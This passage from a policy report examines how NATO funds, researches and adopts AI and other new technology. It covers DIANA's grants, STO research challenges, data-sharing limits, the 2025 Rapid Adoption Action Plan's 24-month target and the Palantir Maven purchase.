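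DIANA's grants are small. A company that wins both grants receives €400,000, while Jorge Ricart puts the usual range for a seed round, one of the first investments in a start-up, at $1 million to $4 million. A company trying to make AI software reliable enough for combat could easily spend €400,000 before it had anything to sell. More grant money would directly help a company at that stage.

In 2024 DIANA was unable to spend or commit €3.2 million of its budget, including €2.9 million meant for its programmes. This suggests that a larger budget would not have achieved much that year. DIANA was still hiring staff, however, so the surplus does not prove that it would have enough money in later years.

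The reply to the charge of under-funding is that companies need customers more than grants. Suppose the camera firm has finished its software and costs €500,000 a year to run. If its first military order takes two years, it needs €1 million to survive, and the two DIANA grants together cover less than half of that. Doubling the grants would add €400,000. Cutting the wait to six months would save €750,000, and the firm could also show investors a real customer. The numbers are invented, but in general, the longer a company waits for an order, the smaller the share of its costs that any plausible grant can cover.

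The people running both bodies seem to have moved towards this view. Appathurai put rapid adoption among his aims for DIANA, and Murray told Sifted in 2025 that the fund would concentrate more on capabilities that NATO countries could buy. NATO has also begun to work on procurement, through its Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025 and a marketplace for counter-drone technology, which it launched on 5 November (NATO, 2026). When the fund announced its investment in Stark, it said that Europe's problem was no longer innovating but scaling. This is not neutral evidence, because the fund was explaining its own investment, but a factory that makes thousands of drones a month does need buyers.

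So purchasing is probably the tighter limit for companies with a tested product, and money for those still trying to make one work. To find out how many of its companies fall into each group, DIANA could start with the ten that entered the second phase in 2024 and ask each whether it ran out of money before its product was ready, or had a working product that no ally ordered.

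## Changes to research priorities and the push for faster adoption

While the allies were setting up DIANA, the STB began to change how it set priorities for the STO's joint research. In 2025 allied leaders turned to the time armed forces take to buy new technology and put it to use.

### New ways to steer research

In February 2021 more than 180 people played an online game in which sixteen teams tried out new technologies in fictional military scenarios. The STO used the results to look for gaps in that year's research. Between May and July the STB held eight online reviews, or "deep dives", with the scientific committees and the maritime centre. The committees described their work, raised topics of interest and asked the board for guidance, according to NATO STO's highlights report for 2021. The reviews gave the board better information but did not change or speed up the procedure for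 starting an AI project.

A larger change came in March 2022, when the board created "challenges". In each one, a lead country promotes a topic that fits the medium-term funding priorities of national governments. Within 12 months, the challenge must produce a description of the problem and a list of suggested projects for the committees, according to NATO STO's *2022 Highlights Report*.

The first four challenges covered cognitive warfare (attempts to influence how people think), hypersonic weapons, climate change and quantum technology. Norway led the cognitive warfare challenge, and its workshop that November produced 14 draft projects. None of the four challenges was about AI, but the STO already had 27 activities that dealt mainly with AI and with what armed forces need before they can use it.

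Suppose Norway had proposed a challenge on image recognition in Arctic light instead. It could have brought interested laboratories together and given their governments time to find money. Each draft project would then have gone to a committee and, under the rules for 2024, would still have needed four willing states. The challenge could also have delayed the start of the research. In the slowest case, it would have taken a year, followed by a six-month wait for the next committee meeting and three years for a full-length task group, for a total of four and a half years.

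The STO's forecasting had a similar problem with pace. Throughout 2022, experts from nine allied and partner countries studied what AI would mean for defence, and the STO expected the main findings in the first half of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the year of study was nearly over.

In 2023 the board approved a 2024–2030 strategy for the joint programme. It called for organisational changes to keep the programme the "forum of choice" for joint defence research. The most notable early step was a new committee, Technology and Science Incubation, which the STO created in 2024 and which began work in 2025. Quantum technology is one of its two themes, and it is building on the earlier quantum challenge, according to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*. The AI projects in the same report belonged to older committees, such as those for sensors and information systems, so the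 new committee did more for quantum research than for AI.

None of these changes took away a state's right to decline to take part.

A broader reorganisation was under way in 2026. The programme now has nine committees and more than 450 activities, up from more than 300 in 2021, according to Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*. New Capability Coordination Groups are meant to connect research with military needs. This blog post was prepared with help from Microsoft Copilot, so its details are less reliable than the STO's own reports. Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* also describes a restructuring, which Patrick Aufort inherited on 1 July when he succeeded John-Mikal Størdal as director of the Collaboration Support Office. Aufort previously ran France's defence innovation agency.

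### The strategy of June 2025

Defence ministers endorsed a new Science and Technology Strategy on 5 June 2025. It replaced the strategy of 2018, according to Seawaves, which reposted NATO's announcement. The new strategy supports the 2022 Strategic Concept, in which the allies set out NATO's main tasks and the threats it faces, and it draws on an STO forecast of trends up to 2045. It has three goals:

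- "Anticipate and invest" means identifying the fields that are likely to matter, attracting and keeping experts in them, and funding the work.
- "Safeguard and protect" covers the security of experts, meetings and information, along with NATO's principles for responsible use.
- "Orchestrate and energise" is about closer coordination, direct contact between researchers and soldiers, and faster use of results.

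The strategy also maps the parts of NATO that produce or use research. The innovation community is an obvious addition since 2018, because neither DIANA nor the NATO Innovation Fund existed then. (The strategy calls the fund the "NATO Investment Fund".)

| Community | Main committees and bodies | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | STO | Joint research and scientific advice |
| Military | Military Committee; Allied Command Transformation | Defines military requirements and promotes adoption |
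| Armaments | Conference of National Armaments Directors; NATO Support and Procurement Agency | Procurement policy and multinational purchases |
| Digital | Digital Policy Committee; NATO Communications and Information Agency | Develops and runs digital services |
| Defence planning | Defence Policy and Planning Committee | Oversees the NATO Defence Planning Process |
| Innovation | Deputy Permanent Representatives Committee; DIANA; NATO Innovation Fund | Supports companies with dual-use technology |
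| Science diplomacy | Political and Cooperative Security Committee | Research grants involving partner countries |
| Intelligence | Military and civilian intelligence committees | Assesses what rivals can do |

The allies set up these bodies independently. For the Arctic software, STO scientists might study the method while Allied Command Transformation defined what soldiers needed and DIANA supported a company. The communications agency might then connect the product to a network, and the procurement agency could buy it jointly if several allies wanted it. The STO's charter makes it the focal point for coordinating research, but none of these bodies has authority over the whole process.

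In the strategy, NATO (2025) admitted that putting technology into use quickly requires resources and coordination "at a level that does not exist in NATO at this time". Parliamentarians had made much the same complaint for years. However, the strategy sets no budget or deadline and transfers no authority. In it, NATO calls for the organisation and its members to ensure "appropriate funding" and acknowledges that the system's capacity depends on sovereign national decisions.

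### How far outside criticism influenced the changes

The STO linked some of its work directly to the NATO 2030 agenda that leaders agreed in June 2021. Its report for that year mentions climate research at sea, cooperation with partner countries and work on how to support DIANA and benefit from it. The STO also listed several AI studies under the NATO 2030 heading, including one on meaningful human control of AI systems, though these studies may have begun for other reasons.

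The strategy for EDTs, which the Reflection Group had asked for, is a better example. In March 2021, a month after ministers endorsed it, a committee of allied deputy ambassadors gave the STO several tasks, including reviews of its research on autonomous and quantum technologies and a contribution to a study of rivals' progress. These tasks produced advice for officials rather than new AI research. The strategy was also not entirely the group's doing, because the allies had a roadmap for EDTs before the group existed.

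The STO gave other reasons for the research challenges, citing the growing importance of EDTs, signs that national defence research budgets would rise, and the funding priorities of member states. In the 2024 report, Størdal attributed the growth of the joint programme to "changing national priorities and military needs". Neither the STO nor Størdal mentioned the Reflection Group or the Parliamentary Assembly in these explanations.

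Outside criticism may still have had some indirect influence. The NATO 2030 agenda included a proposal for a new Strategic Concept, which leaders adopted in 2022 and which the 2025 research strategy supports. The STO also briefed both the Advisory Group and the Assembly in 2021, so its officials knew the critics. But Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a month before the board created the challenges. The invasion gave governments a much stronger reason to spend more on research than any expert report did. The criticism probably affected NATO's general agenda more than it affected the board's choice of research.

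### Why AI data stays inside single projects

In its highlights report for 2025, the STO described data sharing in the joint programme as "largely limited to individual Research Task Groups", with "no standardized mechanism" for sharing data between groups or countries. Laryssa McGlashon, a junior research fellow, quotes both passages in the NATO Association of Canada's *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*.

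This slows AI research because a model learns from examples, and military examples are often rare. If a Norwegian-led group had 10,000 winter images, and a camouflaged vehicle appeared in one of every 200, the group would have 50 useful examples. If it kept a fifth of its images for testing, the test would include only ten vehicles, and a single miss would change the measured detection rate by ten percentage points. Pooling images from five similar groups would increase the number of test vehicles to 50 and reduce the effect of one miss to two points.

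Pooling images would also make the test more demanding. A model that works on images from one Norwegian range may have learned features specific to that range or to a particular camera. Testing it on images from Finland or Canada would help to show whether it has. Without access to such images, researchers may have to wait until the next winter to run another field trial, even if a different NATO group already has suitable ones.

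The STO's Data and Sharing Hub is meant to give groups the common mechanism they lack for sharing data. A useful hub would let the Norwegian group find another group's images, see how its researchers had labelled them and check who was allowed to use them. Labels matter because combining two laboratories' files could make the model worse if one records every tracked vehicle as a tank and the other separates tanks from troop carriers.

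A hub alone cannot persuade governments to release data. McGlashon argues that differing security classifications and companies' ownership rights prevent allies from pooling datasets or checking models together. NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC, 2025) found similar obstacles in military operations, where overly restrictive rules delayed or blocked information sharing and countries lacked a standard way to request information from one another.

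The maritime centre has a catalogue that lets NATO bodies and member states find and use data the centre has collected, according to CMRE's *Maritime Resource Enablers*. Sharing is easier for the centre because it is a single laboratory publishing its own data, whereas a task group may need permission from several governments. NATO says the allies have also agreed to establish an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, a wider framework for secure sharing. McGlashon does not say how much data the STO's hub holds or how many groups use it, which would be the simplest measures of whether it is working.

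### A target of 24 months

Better data would help researchers build reliable AI, but armed forces would still have to buy it. At a summit in The Hague on 25 June 2025, allied leaders endorsed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) to shorten that process. The plan sets a target of 24 months "in general" from identifying a need to acquiring a product and integrating it into allied forces.

The plan includes two shorter targets. Market research should generally take three months, and testing and integration should finish within 12 months of finding a possible solution. If these steps follow one another, they leave nine months for everything else, including the contract and delivery.

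The plan's 24-month target is loosely defined. One passage gives forces 24 months to integrate a product, while another requires only that they have begun integrating it by then. The difference could be large for AI software, since connecting it to secure networks and training its users may take longer than buying it. A footnote also allows the timeline to vary with the type of product and its maturity, so an ally could miss the target by a year and still claim to have followed the plan.

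Some of the measures would directly help small companies. Under a voluntary partnership, one ally could buy a product that another ally's innovation agency had already selected by competition, without holding a second competition. If the Norwegian agency chose the camera firm's software, for example, Canada could buy it directly. NATO would also award "innovation badges" to products that had passed tests. It would share its defence planning priorities with the national bodies that run innovation programmes, which is the clearest response so far to the Reflection Group's request to connect new technology with defence planning. The plan includes the phrase "technology adoption race", which Leona Alleslev had used in 2020, although its drafters may not have taken the idea from her.

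Governments are responsible for carrying out the plan, and they promised only "adequate resources" under their own budget procedures. In February, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, had asked for at least 25% of allied common budgets to go into emerging technologies such as AI. The leaders did not adopt a fixed share, which would have benefited DIGITALEUROPE's members but would also have been easy to check.

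### The Maven purchase and the price of speed

NATO had already bought one AI system much faster than this. In March 2025 it acquired the Maven Smart System from Palantir, a US software company, for its operational command in Europe. The system combines information from many sources and uses AI to help military staff identify targets and plan operations. NATO reportedly completed the purchase about six months after setting out its requirement.

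Six months is a quarter of the time allowed by the action plan, but the two periods are not quite comparable, because the six months ended with the purchase and the plan also covers at least the start of integration. NATO was also buying for its own command, so it did not need 32 defence ministries to place orders, and the US military already used a version of the product. A small company with an unfamiliar tool would have a harder time. The purchase is good evidence that NATO's procedures allow it to buy quickly when one buyer wants a mature product.

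The main risk is dependence on Palantir. Once staff have learned its system and connected their data to it, changing supplier becomes expensive, and the company gains bargaining power over prices and updates. NATO can limit this dependence by keeping its data in formats that other products can read and by testing alternatives before it renews a contract. It also needs to test major updates itself, because a change to an AI model can alter the errors it makes.

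Governments often choose domestic companies for cloud services, as France did with Thales. This reduces dependence on foreign firms but can leave allied forces with systems that don't exchange data. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a US think tank, found that most digital services within the alliance could not work together. It recommends that contracts require allies' systems to communicate with each other. This would be a sensible condition for AI software too, whoever supplies it.

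### Results by late 2026

A NATO official called the 24-month goal achievable, according to the UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. In May 2026, however, NATO's head of industry and innovation acknowledged that challenges remained, according to Shephard Media's *Ukraine and NATO look to industry to boost capability plans*.

At their summit in Ankara that July, the allies agreed a follow-up, the Innovation Scale-Up Package. In it, NATO reported that work had begun on a catalogue of new products that could help allies meet their capability targets, and that trials at its new test ranges were under way. It also said that the first round of Task Force X in the Baltic, which brings new technology into deployed units, had been successful. NATO did not say how long any ally had taken to adopt a product.

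The most useful new commitment for DIANA's companies is the Allies' agreement to link innovation challenges to contracting routes identified in advance, where this would help to meet essential military requirements. The camera firm could then know before it applied who might buy its software and how. It would still have no guarantee of an order, but it would not be left to start looking for a buyer only after finishing the programme.

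Other parts of the package matter less for AI software. The NATO Engine, a network that matches companies with spare factory capacity, began a pilot in July. It should help a drone maker more than a software firm, which can copy its product at almost no cost. NATO also published a list of five areas where it wants new ideas, including air defence, logistics and medical evacuation. AI could contribute to all five, but the list describes military problems and reserves no money for any technology.

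It is too early to say whether the allies will meet the main target. An ally that identified a need on the day leaders endorsed the plan has until June 2027 to adopt a product. Its shorter targets, to finish market research by September 2025 and testing by September 2026, have already fallen due, and governments could now publish when they completed each step.
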